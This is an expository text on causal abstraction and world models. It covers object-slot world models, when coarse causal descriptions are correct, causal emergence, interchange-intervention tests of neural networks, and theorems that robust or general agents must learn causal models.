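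An early design of this kind comes from Kipf, van der Pol and Welling (2019), in *Contrastive Learning of Structured World Models*. Their network divides an image among a fixed number of slots, each meant to hold one object, and a shared encoder turns each slot's part of the image into a short list of numbers. To predict the next state, the network computes a message for every ordered pair of objects, then updates each object from its own numbers, any action applied to it and the sum of the messages it receives:

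message(i → j) = f(zᵢ, zⱼ)

change in zⱼ = g(zⱼ, aⱼ, sum of messages to j)

Here zⱼ is the list of numbers for object j and aⱼ is the action. The functions f and g are the same for all objects, so whatever the network learns about one collision applies to others. The number of messages per step grows roughly with the square of the number of objects, from 6 for three objects to 9,900 for a hundred. Kipf and colleagues suggest limiting messages to near neighbours, which would make the number of messages grow only in proportion to the number of objects.

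Earlier networks learned mostly by reconstructing pixels, which can leave out small but important objects, such as the ball in front of static. Kipf and colleagues instead compared predicted states with actual ones. With this comparison alone, the network could make every prediction correct by giving every image the same numbers. To prevent this, their training also pushes the state for a randomly chosen image away from the actual next state, until the two are at least a set distance apart. The method is called contrastive learning because it contrasts true and false continuations.

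Kipf and colleagues tested the design on block-pushing puzzles, two Atari games and a simulation of three bodies under gravity. The puzzles had about 6.4 million states, and the training data covered at most about 100,000 steps, so most arrangements were new to the network. They report that the network predicted many steps ahead and did better than typical pixel-based models in the environments with the clearest structure.

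More recent models use slots to plan. A robot's program predicts the results of many sequences of actions and chooses the one that ends closest to the goal, so a smaller state means less computation for each prediction. *Slot-MPC* (2026) reports that slots reduce the number of dimensions by 99 per cent compared with DINO-WM, a world model that keeps a description of every patch of the image, and that planning is more efficient.

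To find out how much the slots contribute, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026), in *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, kept the planner and the prediction network fixed and varied the slots by using snapshots of a slot-finding network from different stages of training. They measured how cleanly each snapshot separated the objects. In a task of pushing a T-shaped block to a target, separation quality correlated at 0.96 with planning success. Other features of the network presumably also improved between snapshots, so the correlation does not prove that better separation was the cause. The benefit also levelled off once the slots were good, and did so early in a second task with cubes.

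The model succeeded in 84.7 per cent of attempts with good slots, and in 74.7 per cent with slots from an older slot-finder that often broke objects into pieces. With the older slot-finder, success rose to 85.3 per cent when the model also received the robot's own position and extra training in predicting hidden slots from the visible ones. In C-JEPA, an earlier object-based model, that training was meant to teach the network how objects interact. But Nazirjonov and colleagues found that without the robot's position it worsened results with both slot-finders, which suggests that it was not mainly teaching interactions.

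The evidence is mixed on whether object slots also help when the scene changes, as one would expect them to. The slot model coped best when objects changed in appearance, but DINO-WM, which has no slots, was almost as robust. LeWM, which compresses the whole image into a single list of numbers and learns its visual features from scratch, did far worse. Nazirjonov and colleagues attribute most of the robustness to the first two models' use of visual features from networks pretrained on other images. The slot model used a newer version of these features than DINO-WM, which may account for part of its small lead.

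All three models failed when the objects changed shape. A new shape changes how an object makes contact and turns when pushed, and giving the object its own slot does not model how contact works. The slots lack the separate mechanisms that let the structured pendulum model predict correctly after someone cuts the string.

Some scenes have no clear objects. The blobs in a lava lamp merge and split, and a fire has no fixed parts. The survey *World Models* (2026) lists the need for a clean division into separate objects as a main weakness of object-based models, along with the growing number of object pairs.

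Researchers can also look for parts after a model has learned to predict. Kotar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *World Modeling with Probabilistic Structure Integration*, trained a network on internet video to predict patches of an image from other patches, with no slots built in. To find an object, they specify a hypothetical movement of one patch and check which other patches the network predicts will move with it. They then turn the outlines into new tokens and continue training, which they report improves the network's predictions. The parts found can depend on the movement chosen. For example, pushing a saucer also moves the cup on it, but lifting the cup leaves the saucer behind.

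## When a coarse description is causally correct

In the theory of causal abstraction, a coarse causal model is correct if it predicts the same effects of interventions as the detailed model it summarises. For example, a single variable can stand for both a cup and its saucer if the only intervention is pushing the saucer, but not if someone might also lift the cup.

### Two routes to one answer

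Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, state the condition with two maps. The map τ summarises a state, turning the values of all the detailed variables into values of the coarse ones. The map ω translates an intervention on the detailed variables into an intervention on the coarse ones. Let L(i) be the outcome of intervention i in the detailed model, and H(j) the outcome of intervention j in the coarse model. Then, for every allowed i,

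τ(L(i)) = H(ω(i))

On the left, we intervene on the detailed model and then summarise the result. On the right, we summarise the intervention and use the coarse model to compute the result. If the models contain noise, both sides are probability distributions, which must be identical.

Rubenstein and colleagues illustrate failure with cholesterol. The blood carries it in two forms, LDL and HDL, and doctors once treated the total as a cause of heart disease. When experimenters put patients on diets that changed the total, some found that raising it increased the disease and others found the opposite. On the account that Rubenstein and colleagues adopt, LDL raises the risk and HDL lowers it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that

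risk = 2 × LDL − HDL

A diet that raises LDL by 10 raises total cholesterol by 10 and the risk of heart disease by 20. A diet that raises HDL by 10 also raises total cholesterol by 10, but it lowers the risk by 10. The coarse model represents both diets as "raise total cholesterol by 10", so no equation linking the total to the risk can be right for both. The total might still predict heart disease well among people who choose their own diets.

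One remedy is to keep LDL and HDL separate, and another is to allow fewer interventions. If the only available diet always adds 7 units of LDL for every 3 of HDL, raising total cholesterol by 10 units always raises the risk by 11, so the total works as a causal variable for that diet. A coarse model is therefore correct only for a stated set of interventions. Rubenstein and colleagues note that their own examples would fail if they allowed more interventions.

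Averages can also satisfy the condition. Suppose several causes act on several effects, and each effect is a weighted sum of the causes plus noise. If every cause has the same total influence, the average cause determines the average effect, apart from noise. For example, one heater might warm the kitchen by 3 degrees per unit of power and the hall by 1, while another warms each room by 2. Both add 4 degrees in all, so the average temperature depends only on the average power. If the second heater warmed each room by 3 degrees instead, we would also need to know how the power was divided. Total cholesterol fails the condition because LDL and HDL have unequal influences, 2 and −1.

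A coarse description can also summarise behaviour over time. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that, for a linear process that settles to fixed values, a model of those values alone can be exact if the noise is constant and each intervention holds its variable fixed throughout. Such a model cannot represent a brief intervention, much as a single pressure cannot describe a gas just after someone removes a partition.

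The translation ω must also preserve the order of interventions. Suppose a hot tap and a cold tap feed one pipe, and the hot tap delivers one litre a minute when open. Closing the cold tap fixes the flow at one litre a minute, and closing the hot tap as well stops it. In the detailed model, someone can carry out these steps one after the other. In a coarse model that contains only the flow, they become "set the flow to one" and "set the flow to zero", which contradict each other. Rubenstein and colleagues exclude this coarse model because it misrepresents which actions can be combined, even though each prediction is correct on its own.

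### Abstractions in name only

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) shows that this definition still lets in too much. Suppose a model of the tide and a model of an election allow no interventions, and the background conditions of each are certain. Each model then has only one possible outcome. A map that sends every state of the tide to the actual election result satisfies the equation, and a similar map works in the other direction, so the definition counts these unrelated models as abstractions of each other.

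To prevent this, Beckers and Halpern require the equation to hold for all background conditions, whatever their probabilities. They also require τ to map at least one detailed state to each coarse state. Finally, τ determines ω, so the modeller can't choose it freely. A detailed intervention leaves a set of detailed states possible, and τ maps these to a set of coarse states. If that set is exactly the set of coarse states in which certain coarse variables have certain values, the intervention translates to setting those variables to those values. Otherwise it has no translation.

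Their example of an object in the Earth's gravity shows the effect of these rules. The detailed variables are the object's velocity v, height h and mass m, and the coarse ones are its kinetic energy ½mv² and its potential energy 9.81mh. Suppose we set the mass to 2 kilograms. An object of that mass can have any combination of energies, given a suitable speed and height, so setting the mass corresponds to no intervention in the coarse model. That model therefore predicts no change. But if the object had a mass of 1 kilogram and was moving at 1 metre per second at a height of 1 metre, both of its energies double. The two energies become a correct abstraction only if we forbid changing the mass alone and allow interventions that set velocity, height and mass together.

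Mass is a problem because it helps determine both energies. This can't happen in what Beckers and Halpern call a constructive abstraction, because each coarse variable is computed from its own separate group of detailed variables. The modeller can ignore any detailed variables left over. In one of their examples, 99 voters fall into three groups that respond differently to two advertisements. The coarse model keeps the advertisements, the number of votes from each group and the winner. It can be used to predict what happens if the campaign airs an advertisement, but not what happens if voter 3 changes her mind, because one vote doesn't fix her group's total.

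Beckers and Halpern expect this type to be the most useful in practice. They conjectured that, under minor technical conditions, an abstraction that supports every coarse intervention must be constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of abstractions that support every coarse intervention but are not constructive.

Even with these rules, a worthless model can satisfy the equation. If the coarse model has only one state, both routes always end there. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) calls a network that predicts the results of actions faithful only if it also gives different codes to different states of the environment. This requirement rules out the one-state model, but it also rules out every simplification that discards information about the state. Causal abstraction lets the modeller decide how much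 information to discard.

### Approximate abstractions

Few scientific models satisfy the equation exactly. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) uses El Niño as an example. In 2016, Chalupka and colleagues searched for a coarse causal model of winds and sea surface temperatures on a grid over the equatorial Pacific. One of the coarse temperature states they found corresponded to what people commonly call El Niño. But wind patterns that counted as the same coarse cause did not have exactly the same coarse effect.

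Beckers and colleagues measure such a mismatch by the largest distance between the ends of the two routes, across all allowed interventions and background conditions. If this distance is at most α, the coarse model is an approximate abstraction with error α, and it is exact when the error is zero. The user chooses the distance measure, and can give no weight to variables that don't matter for the purpose.

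In the cholesterol example, suppose one diet raises LDL by 10, which changes risk by +20, and another raises HDL by 10, which changes risk by −10. The best single prediction for "raise total cholesterol by 10" is then the midpoint, a rise in risk of 5, which is wrong by 15 for both diets.

Judging a coarse description by its worst case can be too strict. Someone could set a room's temperature to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan almost never does this. Beckers and colleagues therefore also define an average error, which weights the error from each detailed way of carrying out the coarse intervention by how likely that way is. If nine diets in ten raise LDL and one raises HDL, predicting a rise of 20 is exactly right for the nine and off by 30 for the other, so the average error is 3.

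But that figure holds only while the mix of diets stays the same. If doctors switched to diets that raise HDL, the same model would be wrong by 30 every time, even though the body would respond to each diet as before. An average error is therefore useful for judging how accurate a model will be for routine actions, but it is a poor guide to its accuracy for new ones.

Errors can also grow when a detailed model is reduced to a coarse one. The ideal gas law approximates collisions between particles as frictionless and elastic, then replaces the particles' kinetic energies with a temperature. This works well because the average is insensitive to small errors. But a millimetre's error in a tennis ball's path, though negligible in the detailed model, may change the result in a coarse model that records only who won the point.

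### From predictive classes to causal classes

A barometer's reading predicts the weather without affecting it, and no amount of extra detail in the reading would change that. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) adds that the same reading may well affect something else, such as whether we pack an umbrella.

A model that predicts the results of actions can also predict well while being wrong about causes. Suppose a network learns from recordings of drivers who brake when they see a child, and the child steps into the camera's view a moment later. The network may learn that a child tends to appear after somebody brakes. That prediction is good for these drivers, but braking does not cause the child to appear. According to Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, a prediction learned from recorded actions gives the effect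 of an intervention if the actions were random or, more generally, if nothing unmeasured influenced both the action and the outcome once we know the state. Every action must also have some chance of occurring in every state.

Chalupka and colleagues ask how much a good predictor has learned about causes. In their example, an observer sees black-and-white images that may contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar or both. The horizontal bar makes the observer more likely to react in a certain way. The vertical bar doesn't affect the reaction, but a hidden factor both produces the bar and makes the reaction more likely.

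Suppose that the reaction has a baseline probability of 0.1, that a horizontal bar adds 0.3, and that the hidden factor, which is present half the time, adds 0.4. When we only observe images, a vertical bar means that the factor is present. When we paint the image ourselves, the vertical bar is independent of the factor, which then adds 0.2 on average.

| Bars in the image | Probability of the reaction if we observe the image | Probability if we paint it |
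|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Vertical | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Horizontal | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Two images belong to the same predictive class if the reaction is equally probable after observing either one, and to the same causal class if it is equally probable after painting either one. Predictive classes resemble predictive states, but they concern a single reaction instead of the whole future. The table has four predictive classes and two causal classes, and each causal class is a union of two predictive ones. By the causal coarsening theorem, for almost all probability distributions that produce a given set of predictive classes, the causal classes are unions of those classes.

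"Almost all" means that the exceptions depend on exact coincidences. Suppose the horizontal bar added 0.4 instead of 0.3. Observing either a vertical bar or a horizontal bar would then give a probability of 0.5, so the two images would be in the same predictive class. Painting them would still give different probabilities, 0.3 and 0.7. A learner that only predicts would not need to distinguish these images, although they have different effects.

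The proof shows why such coincidences are rare. Chalupka and colleagues take two images with different effects and vary how often the hidden factors produce each one. The two images give the same prediction exactly when these frequencies satisfy a polynomial equation. Since the equation does not hold everywhere, its solutions have zero volume, just as a curve on a page has no area.

The theorem allows unobserved common causes of the image and the reaction, but it assumes that images and hidden factors take discrete values, that the reaction comes after the image, and that the image does not depict the reaction. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) generalises the theorem to group effects as well as causes. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) extends it to continuous quantities by dividing them into bins.

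The theorem implies that a learner that only predicts, if its predictions are exact, almost certainly already makes every distinction that matters for the effects of images. But it also makes other distinctions, and it cannot tell from observations alone which of them to drop. It needs an experiment to find out that painting a vertical bar does nothing. In principle, one experiment for each predictive class is enough, so four would do here. Testing every image separately would take 2¹⁰⁰ experiments even if the images had only 10 by 10 pixels.

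Real learners do not have exact probabilities, so near coincidences matter too. To distinguish a probability of 0.50 from one of 0.49 with reasonable confidence, a learner needs about 20,000 observations of each image. The theorem also doesn't apply to images that never occur, because they have no observational probability.

An experiment by Chalupka and colleagues shows how much practical work remains. They gave each image the causal label of its predictive class, trained a small network on the labelled images, and used the network to alter images so as to add or remove the cause. Almost 40 per cent of these alterations failed at first. After twenty rounds of testing altered images and retraining the network on the results, about 6 per cent failed.

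### Is one level the right one?

A system can have several correct causal descriptions, from detailed to coarse. Philosophers have proposed that cause and effect should be "proportional", meaning that their levels of detail should match. For example, an on-off switch suits an ordinary light bulb, and a dimmer suits a dimmable one. Shin and colleagues mention an exception, in which a sensible model of an election links the number of votes to the single fact of who won.

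In 2024, Kinney and Lombrozo proposed that the right level of description depends on the decision at hand. They measure how much an intervention on the cause reveals about the effect, and allow a model to drop detail as long as this doesn't make the decision worse. In their experiments, people preferred simpler causal explanations when these left out nothing relevant to the decision. On this view, no level is privileged, because different people make different decisions about the same system.

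Erik Hoel and colleagues gave a different answer in 2013. They proposed a measure called effective information, which can be higher for a coarse description than for a detailed one. It is the mutual information between a system's initial state and its state one step later, when the system is started in each of its possible states equally often.

Suppose a system has four states. A, B and C each lead to one of those three at random, and D leads only to itself. If we set the current state uniformly at random, the next state has 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing which state we set reduces this to about 1.19 bits on average, so the effective information is about 0.81 bits. Merging A, B and C into a single state, "not D", leaves two states that each lead only to themselves, and the effective information rises to 1 bit. Hoel and colleagues call such a gain "causal emergence".

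The gain arises because setting the four detailed states equally often puts the system in D a quarter of the time, while setting the two coarse states equally often puts it there half the time. If we use the second mix of interventions at both levels, the detailed description also gives exactly 1 bit. Under the same interventions, a summary can never carry more information than the states it summarises. The gain therefore depends on treating the states at each level as equally likely, which nothing in the system requires.

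Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee objected in 2022 that Hoel's coarse variables can make interventions ambiguous. To see this in the four-state example, suppose that C now has a 10 per cent chance of leading to D and otherwise moves to A, B or C at random. Merging A, B and C still raises effective information, from about 0.73 to 0.89 bits. But, as in the cholesterol example, "set the system to not D" no longer has a definite effect. If the system is set to A, the next state is never D, but if it is set to C, the next state is D one time in ten.

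Eberhardt and Lee also objected that the order of simplification matters on Hoel's account. Leaving out a variable and then coarsening the rest can give a different model from doing these steps in the reverse order. A level of description that depends on this order is hard to defend.

Fernando Rosas and colleagues offered another criterion in 2024. A coarse level is informationally closed if the detailed past says no more about the coarse future than the coarse past does:

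I(detailed past; coarse future) = I(coarse past; coarse future)

Someone who can predict what a computer program will do next may gain nothing from measuring the voltages in the chip, in which case the program-level description is closed. In the original four-state system, the distinction between D and not D is also closed, but it stops being closed once C can lead to D, because knowing that the state is C rather than A then raises the probability of D. The grouping one would choose by effective information is therefore not closed. Several levels can be closed at once, and Rosas and colleagues arrange them in a hierarchy instead of choosing one.

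The closure equation describes only observed behaviour, so it can't replace an intervention test. For example, a station clock might copy a master clock once a minute. Its current reading predicts its next one perfectly, and knowing the master clock's reading doesn't improve the prediction. But if somebody turns the station clock forward an hour, the master clock corrects it at the next update, while a model containing only the station clock predicts that it will stay an hour fast.

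The phrase "causal emergence" now also covers measures of prediction. In *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, Pigozzi and Levin (2026) use it for information about a network's future that is available from the whole network but not from its parts. They tracked this quantity while agents learned six tasks, from balancing a pendulum to surviving in a simplified version of Minecraft. Early in training, it predicted the final reward better than a set of standard measures did, so it may be useful for monitoring training. But they calculated it from the network's ordinary activity without intervening on the network, so the result does not show that the network contains a coarse causal model.

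### Swapping activity inside a network

The same equation can test whether a neural network carries out a particular algorithm. The algorithm is the coarse model, and the network is the detailed one because it has a structural equation for every neuron. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, develops such a test, called an interchange intervention.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we suspect that it calculates (a + b) + c. We also need a guess about where it keeps the intermediate result, say in ten neurons of the second layer. The test then has three steps:

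1. Run the network on 4, 5, 6 and record the activity of the ten neurons.
2. Run it on 1, 2, 3, for which it should output 6.
3. Run it on 1, 2, 3 again, but replace the activity of the ten neurons with the recorded activity.

If the network uses the a + b held in these neurons, it now works with 9 instead of 3 and should output 9 + 3 = 12. The algorithm also gives 12 if we set its variable a + b to 9, so it matches the network. If the neurons hold a copy of a + b that the rest of the network ignores, the output stays at 6. A probe would find the sum in both cases, but the swap gives evidence of whether the network uses it.

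A single result of 12 does not establish which sum the neurons hold, because each number in the recorded run is three more than its counterpart, so replacing any two of them adds 6 to the output. Recording a run on 10, 20, 30 instead gives a different expected output for each sum. The output should be 33 if the neurons hold a + b, 42 if they hold a + c, and 51 if they hold b + c. Researchers therefore repeat the test on many pairs of inputs and report how often the network's output matches the algorithm's, a measure called interchange intervention accuracy.

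Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their algorithm computed the relation between the sentences by working from smaller phrases to larger ones. A network based on the language model BERT matched parts of this algorithm, but a simpler network did not.

However, a network may spread a variable across a whole layer, so that each neuron also helps to represent other things. Geiger and colleagues published a method in 2023 that handles this by rotating the layer's activity, or describing it along new axes, and then swapping the values along only some of those axes. Training chooses the rotation that makes the network's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible. This finds variables that the older test would miss, but it also fits the map between network and algorithm to the results that the map is supposed to explain.

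### Can any network match any algorithm?

The definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be a rotation, or to be simple in any other way. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, without such a restriction, almost any network matches almost any algorithm. Their main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activity in the network and that the later layers can still produce every output.

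In the adding network, for example, if every input produces different activity, a sufficiently complicated map can recover a, b and c from that activity. When we swap in a new value for a + b, the map can compute the correct total and write back whatever activity makes the remaining layers output it. The test succeeds even if the network never calculated a + b, because the map did the addition.

Sutter and colleagues used language models whose weights were still random to demonstrate the problem. The models could not complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Yet they reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy with a flexible enough map, which shows that a perfect score can come entirely from the map.

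Restricting the map to simple functions such as rotations makes a high score much better evidence, because a rotation can't look up inputs in a table or add numbers for the network. Most researchers already use rotations or other linear maps, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model also fixes a class of simple functions in advance. But Sutter and colleagues point out that restricting the map this way assumes that networks encode variables linearly. If a network stored a variable along a curve, a linear map could miss it, so a failed test would not show that the variable was absent. They see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in exchange for a better match.

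Another reply is to require that the map generalise. Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard argued in 2025 that the question of which computation a system carries out is best studied in connection with generalisation and prediction. For the adding network, a researcher could fit the map on numbers up to 20 and test it on numbers from 21 to 40. A map that was only a lookup table of the old inputs' serial numbers would have no entries for the new ones. The new inputs must differ enough from the old ones, though, because a flexible map can often fill small gaps.

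Generalisation to new numbers is not enough either, because a powerful map might itself learn to add. As a control, the researcher can fit the same type of map to an untrained network of the same design and run the same test. If the untrained network scores as well, the result is not evidence of what the trained one learned. If it scores much worse, the difference must come from training, though training may have helped only by making the inputs easier for the map to read.

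## Arguments that good predictors must learn causes

Interchange interventions test one network at a time. Several researchers have argued, without relying on such tests, that any system that predicts or acts well enough must have learned the causes at work in its environment, however it was trained. How much each argument shows depends on what it counts as "well enough".

### The shortest description

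A ten-minute film of a pendulum, at 25 frames a second and 64 by 64 pixels, contains about 61 million brightness values. A program with the two equations of motion, a starting angle and velocity, and instructions for drawing the bob might take a few thousand characters. It would reproduce everything except the camera noise. The argument from compression generalises from such cases:

1. The shortest description of a large body of data is usually a description of the process that produced it.
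2. Training a network to predict pushes it towards the shortest description.
3. A description that generates the same data as the real process contains the same causes.

The second premise relies on an exact link between prediction and compression. If a forecaster gives probability p to what happens next, a suitable code can record the event in about −log₂ p bits. An event forecast at 50 per cent takes one bit, and one forecast at 99 per cent takes about 0.014 bits, so better forecasts produce shorter files. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in defining a real pattern as one with a finite description that compresses the data better than a plain list does and supports predictions that are clearly better than chance.

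But training adjusts a fixed set of weights until the errors are small. It does not search for the shortest description, which no algorithm can find in general. Freeborn cites a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which large networks learned randomly assigned labels perfectly, although random labels contain no pattern to compress. The same kind of network generalised well when the labels were real. So networks that can memorise don't always do so, but finding some regularity does not mean they have found the shortest description.

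In one of his own examples, Freeborn trained a network with about 700 weights on 262,144 points from an artificial landscape, whose height follows a one-line formula with a cosine ripple, a central peak and a crater. Each unit in the network outputs zero for a negative input and passes on a positive one unchanged, so the network can only join flat pieces together. The result resembled the landscape within the region it was trained on. Outside that region, the formula's ripples continue forever, but the network's outermost pieces can only extend in straight lines. Freeborn suspects that this is typical, and that networks often capture real regularities in fragments, each reliable only locally. The disorderly skull network that Kumar and colleagues trained also fits this description.

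The third premise is the weakest. Suppose a garden sprinkler is on 20 per cent of days. The lawn is wet on 80 per cent of the days when the sprinkler is on and on 30 per cent of the others. One program can generate such records by drawing the sprinkler's state at random and then the lawn's. Another can draw the lawn's state first, making it wet 40 per cent of the time, and then turn the sprinkler on in 40 per cent of the wet cases and about 7 per cent of the dry ones. Both programs need three numbers, and they produce the same statistics. But if somebody wets the lawn with a hose, the first program predicts that the sprinkler will still be on 20 per cent of the time, and the second predicts 40 per cent.

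Compression gives no reason to prefer the first program. Extra assumptions, for instance about the form of the noise, can sometimes break the tie, and so can better data. If the records include days when somebody used the hose, the second program needs an extra rule for them and becomes longer than the first. Ordinary films and texts contain many interventions, because people push, cut and pour things. But whatever made a person act often also affected what happened next, as with the drivers who brake for a child. The compression argument is fairly good when the data include varied interventions with no such hidden common cause, and poor otherwise.

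### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps an outcome steady, such as a thermostat. In their setting, the system is in some state, the regulator responds, and the two together determine the outcome. The regulator is good if it minimizes the outcome's entropy, making the outcome as predictable as possible.

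The good regulator theorem proves much less than the title of its paper suggests. According to *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), it shows only that some best regulator responds to each state in a fixed way instead of at random. The entropy of a mixture of distributions is never lower than the average of their entropies, so a regulator that chooses randomly between two responses to the same state could do at least as well by always using one of them.

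Conant and Ashby call this fixed rule a model because it assigns a response to every state of the system, but that response may be the same for every state. Suppose a lock keeper wants a steady water level in a basin, and closing the gate achieves this regardless of the river's flow. "Keep the gate closed" is then a best rule, and the keeper can follow it without knowing anything about rivers. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) raise the same objection in *General agents contain world models* and do not accept a fixed rule as meaningful evidence of a model.

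A defender could restrict the theorem to systems in which different states need different responses. That would exclude the closed gate but not the thermostat, which turns the heating on below 20 degrees but cannot forecast the temperature an hour from now. A regulator that has only one task can succeed by following a single rule. Two recent theorems from Google DeepMind instead assume that an agent does well in many altered environments or at many different goals.

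### Coping with changes to the environment

Richens and Everitt consider an agent whose payoff depends on its decision and on the state of the environment. The agent's regret is the average payoff it loses by not making the best decision. They assume that somebody changes the environment and tells the agent what the change is, and that the agent's regret stays below a small amount δ for every change in a large set. They conclude that the agent's decisions determine an approximate causal model of all the variables that influence the payoff.

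The garden example shows how the decisions reveal the model. Each morning somebody must choose between boots and shoes before crossing the lawn. Boots earn a point if the lawn is wet and lose a point if it is dry, while shoes always score zero. Boots are the better choice when the chance of a wet lawn is above one half.

We can now measure the sprinkler's effect without looking at the lawn. We announce that we will turn the sprinkler on with probability q and otherwise dry the lawn by hand. The chance of a wet lawn is then 0.8q, so a perfect agent changes to boots once q passes 0.625. The chance of a wet lawn with the sprinkler on is therefore 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. Next we announce that we will turn the sprinkler off with probability q and otherwise soak the lawn. The agent stops wearing boots when q passes about 0.714, which implies that the chance of a wet lawn with the sprinkler off is 0.3.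 The two chances differ, so the sprinkler affects the lawn.

An agent that relied on the reversed program would predict the undisturbed garden perfectly but have high regret once somebody intervened on the sprinkler. It would expect a 40 per cent chance of a wet lawn whatever we did to the sprinkler, so it would wear shoes even when we were certain to turn the sprinkler on. In that case it would lose 0.6 points on average.

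If the agent is imperfect, the recovered model is less accurate. With a permitted regret of 0.1, the agent may choose either footwear whenever the chance of a wet lawn is between 0.45 and 0.55. Its switching point for the first announcement can then be anywhere from about 0.56 to 0.69, and our estimate of the true 0.8 can range from 0.73 to 0.89. Richens and Everitt prove that when the regret δ is small, the error grows in proportion to it, and that weak causal links may be missing from the recovered model.

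The theorem assumes a very large set of changes, including every "local" intervention on every variable in the environment, even variables the agent can't observe. An intervention is local if a variable's new value depends only on its old one, as when somebody fixes it, shifts it by a constant or flips it. The set also includes random mixtures of these interventions, like the two announcements, and changes that hide some of the agent's inputs. It excludes changes to the payoff and the addition of new variables. No real agent is likely to cope with all these changes. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that can handle fewer of them to still reveal part of the causal model. This is plausible, but they have not worked out how much it would reveal.

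An agent can sometimes do without causal knowledge by observing what matters to its decision. If a person can see the lawn, "wear boots when it is wet" is the best rule under every change, and it requires no knowledge of sprinklers. Richens and Everitt exclude such cases by assuming that the best rule depends on how likely the different states of the environment are. They also exclude agents that retrain after a change. The theorem therefore does not apply to robustness that comes from looking and relearning, which may be much of everyday robustness. The proof also does not cover decisions that alter the environment before the reward, as most of a robot's actions do, although Richens and Everitt expect that it could be extended to them.

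The theorem supports the claim that robust agents learn causes, but not the claim that good predictors are robust. Both garden programs fit the same records, so no training method can guarantee low regret from those records alone. Richens and Everitt make this point about transfer learning, in which engineers train a system in one setting and use it in another. Such a system has to solve a causal discovery problem, even if nobody intended it to.

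### Reading a model from choices between goals

In the 2025 theorem, the environment is fixed and the goals vary. Richens and colleagues assume an environment with finitely many states and unchanging rules, in which every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the current state and follows a fixed policy, a rule that gives its next action for each goal and each history of events. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. Richens and colleagues also assume that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

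Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, which opens on 70 per cent of attempts. We offer it a choice. It can raise its left arm and then push the door ten times, succeeding if the door opens at most r times. Or it can raise its right arm and push ten times, succeeding if the door opens more than r times. When r is 6, the chances of success are 0.35 and 0.65, so a perfect agent raises its right arm. When r is 7, they are 0.62 and 0.38, so it raises its left. The switch at 7 out of 10 gives the estimate 0.7. (The arms are only a way to see which option the robot has chosen.)

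An agent that may succeed half as often as the best one could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could be 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. More pushes narrow the range. If P is the true probability of a transition from one state to another after an action, and P̂ is the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit on the error is about 0.75 at depth 2, which is too large to be useful, but it falls to 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.0075 at depth 10,001. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks roughly as δ/√n + 1/n. Even an agent that often fails must therefore encode accurate probabilities if its success rate on very long goals stays within a fixed fraction of the best possible rate.

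Rare events are an exception, and they may be the part of the model that matters most to a safety engineer. For a transition with a probability of one in a thousand, the limit on the error at depth 101 is still almost five times the probability, so an agent could meet the requirement without learning that the event can happen.

An agent whose goals all concern only the next step need not have learned any probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent's choices put no useful limit on the probabilities in this case. For example, to get through one of two doors immediately, an agent only has to know which is more likely to open, and the ranking is the same whether the chances are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1.

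The premise requires competence at a vast range of goals, but the proof uses only n of them. Richens and colleagues also tested agents that violated the premise. In random environments with 20 states and five actions, each agent failed completely at some goals of every depth tested. The average error of the recovered probabilities was still low, and it fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered longer goals.

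They present the theorem as an answer to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so a robot can look at it instead of representing it. The theorem only partly answers him, because the goals in the proof make the robot commit itself with its first movement, before the door has opened once. Looking can't help at that point, so the robot has to forecast. A robot whose tasks let it watch and correct itself as it goes could follow Brooks's advice, and the theorem wouldn't apply to it unless it could also handle the goals that require commitment.

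The recovered probabilities are causal in that they give the effects of the agent's own actions, but they do not give the causal relations among variables that change in the same step. If a sprinkler turns on and the lawn gets wet between one observation and the next, an agent could reach every goal without knowing which affects which. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

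*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments they can only partly observe. This version requires δ to be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between two options always has at least half the best chance of success, and its choices reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. If the robot prefers "the door opens three times in a row" to "the door fails once", then p³ ≥ 1 − p, so p is at least 0.68. If it prefers one failure to four openings in a row, p is at most 0.72.

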